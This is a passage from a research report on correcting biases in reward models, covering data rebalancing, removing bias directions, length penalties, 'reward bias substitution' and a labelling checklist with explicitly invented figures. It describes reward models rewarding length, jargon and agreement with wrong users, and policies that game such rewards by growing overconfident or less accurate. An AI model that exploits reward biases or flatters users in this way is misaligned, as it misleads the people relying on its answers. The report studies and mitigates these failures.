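A reward model may overvalue jargon because jargon and knowledge usually occur together in its training data. Developers can add training pairs in which the two appear separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had measured this problem by rewriting answers, also used rewriting to correct it. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on a mix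 of these pairs and ordinary ones.

After the correction, the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had not overvalued those two features compared with people, so the correction went too far.

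Part of the explanation is that the researchers made every pair so that the answer with the feature lost. A reward model could therefore learn, for example, that lists are bad rather than irrelevant. To teach it to ignore a feature, developers would also need pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

Balancing the data also has risks. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and others in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate overall. The model also failed more than twice as often on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

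### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

Retraining takes time and data, so some methods edit the finished reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged these lists over concise correct answers to school maths problems, and again over wordier versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. They removed it by computing

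h_new = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h points in that direction. The last layer of the reward model then scores h_new.

The researchers tested five reward models by pairing an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer of about 171 words or a padded one of about 477. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes choosing the incorrect answer because the correct one was long. Their developers had overcorrected by training them on data chosen to prevent a preference for length.

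These newer models don't penalize length everywhere. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, gave higher rewards to longer answers on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. So a developer can't describe a reward model's length bias with one number from one kind of prompt.

Removing the wordiness direction reduced the bias in both kinds of model. Removing a direction for uncertainty helped too. Before that correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the length correction, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the statistical test ruled out only a loss of five points or more, and five points is about the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on that benchmark.

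The method failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, although they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A reward model seems to represent good and bad agreement in much the same way.

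Other methods adjust the score itself, by subtracting a fixed amount per character or by estimating how reward rises with length and subtracting the trend. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with a method of their own. It finds the neurons most closely related to length, bold text and other features of style, under 2% of the total, and fixes each at its typical value. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX, picked the better answer:

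| Correction | Better answer has richer style | Similar style | Better answer has plainer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Subtract the length trend | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Fix the style neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Subtracting the trend replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style. Correcting the neurons avoided that problem here, but mainly because it changed so little. It did seem to help when the corrected reward models were used to choose training data for Llama 3. With the other reward model, the new Llama beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 50.1% of the time, up from 47.5% without a correction. The fixed penalty cut the win rate to 40.2%, but gave the best result when the comparison adjusted for length.

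*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses a different set of corrections for each dataset by finding which features most affect scores on that dataset. This raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on another set where style and people's choices conflict. An overcorrected model would also do well on such pairs, so the corrected models should be tested on pairs where the longer or richer answer is better.

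Liu and colleagues also trained policies, which is more informative. With the original reward model, the average answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected one, it grew to only 285 words, and a language model judge rated the answers slightly higher and found them less sycophantic. A second policy gave similar results, except that its quality rating didn't change. The researchers didn't report whether the answers were factually correct or too confident.

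### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues checked both. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted a length penalty from its score:

new reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. The results on separate test questions were:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
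|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have called it a success. But the policy with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong and was slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

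The researchers call this reward bias substitution. When a correction removes the reward for one feature, optimisation can increase another feature that the reward model also overvalues. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging because qualifications take up words and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. They did not test this explanation directly.

The penalty may simply have been too strong, which would also explain the results. Training without it added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little growth to correct, and the strongest penalty pushed average length well below where it began. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that some standard tests miss, but weaker evidence that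 the pressure moved from length to confidence.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, many of them from other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always show whether a correction succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

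A simplified case shows why. Suppose only substance matters, but the reward is substance plus b times length. The correction removes the length term, so the corrected reward now measures substance perfectly, on any test set. Suppose also that the features of the reference model's answers are normally distributed. By the calculation that gave bs²/β for the growth in length, the correction changes the trained policy's average on any other feature by

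−b × Cov(feature, length) / β

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the feature and length tend to rise together in the reference model's own answers. The table sets b and β to 1 and measures every feature in standard deviations, so that covariances are also correlations:

| Correlation of substance with length | Correlation of confidence with length | Change in substance | Change in confidence | Outcome |
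|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row. In the last two rows, the old bonus for length had been steering the policy towards long answers that also had more substance, and the correction removed that benefit. Other models' answers can't show which row applies, even if more features are added to the fixed test, because the rows differ only in how features go together in the reference model's answers. Testing on the reference model's answers would help in this example, but real training can produce answers unlike any the reference model normally gives.

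The researchers also prove that another kind of test is enough. A developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compares their answers on true quality and on every feature that shouldn't matter. In practice the developer has to guess which features to measure, and has to measure quality without relying on the same biased judgements.

Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models with different amounts of noise in their labels. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

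### What thirty published methods reported

A correction can also fail because it targets the wrong comparison. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a 2025 method by Huang and others that subtracts the overall trend between reward and length. Over all answers to all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, mostly because the corrected models favoured shorter answers. With one reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

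The method from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same test and improved results on general prompts for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Another 12 reported that the trained policy or its selected answers improved, but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were.

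Many of the methods may work well, but readers can't tell from the published results which ones removed a bias and which moved it elsewhere.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two reference models from different families. The test should measure the answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report the spread of rewards before and after the correction, because a wider spread acts like a smaller β. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the first was too strong, but if none does, the correction is probably removing something useful.

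### A checklist for one labelling project

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 comparisons over six weeks at 50 cents each. Another 1,000 judgements would add $500, or 5%, and could let the developer answer most of this report's questions about the project's raters. For every judgement, the developer records who made it and when, how long the rater had been working, which model wrote each answer, which answer was on the left and which version of the instructions applied.

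The extra judgements look like ordinary work to the annotators. The results below are invented:

| Extra judgements | Result | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs from week one, judged again in week six by randomly chosen annotators | Longer answer wins 52%, then 62% | The pool now gives more credit for length |
| 200 pairs shown to the same person at least a week later | Same choice 75% of the time | Even an ideal reward model could match only about 85% of single labels |
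| 200 pairs with the same content, one answer padded by 40 words | Padded answer wins 59% | The pool gives undeserved credit for length |
| 200 answers with one planted error, half in plain prose and half in polished prose | Annotators find 70% of errors in plain answers and 52% in polished ones | Polish makes errors harder to notice |

The rise from 52% to 62% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. The developer repeats the comparison using only annotators who worked in both weeks, to see whether individual annotators changed their standards or new annotators brought different ones.

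The first and third rows also give the size of the correction. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 52% to 62% means the credit for the extra length grew by about 0.4. Because the answers were the same both times, none of that growth comes from better content. In the padded pairs, the undeserved credit for 40 words was about 0.36. Subtracting only the undeserved credit preserves the reward for useful content, while adjusting for the whole relationship between length and preference would reduce it. The problem in the last row needs a different remedy, such as more time per answer or a separate fact check before annotators choose.

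After training the reward model, the developer tests it separately on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If the correction raises accuracy when the better answer is shorter but lowers it when the better answer is longer, the correction is too strong.

The developer next does short training runs from two starting models, with and without the correction. Suppose the correction reduces the average answer length from 310 words to 265 but lowers accuracy on 1,000 questions with known answers from 71% to 66%. Stated confidence and agreement with mistaken users stay the same. This is overcorrection with no sign of substitution among the features measured, so the developer halves the correction and repeats the test.

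Finally, people compare answers from the policies without knowing which policy wrote each one. The developer mixes in some of the week-one pairs to check whether the raters' standard has moved.
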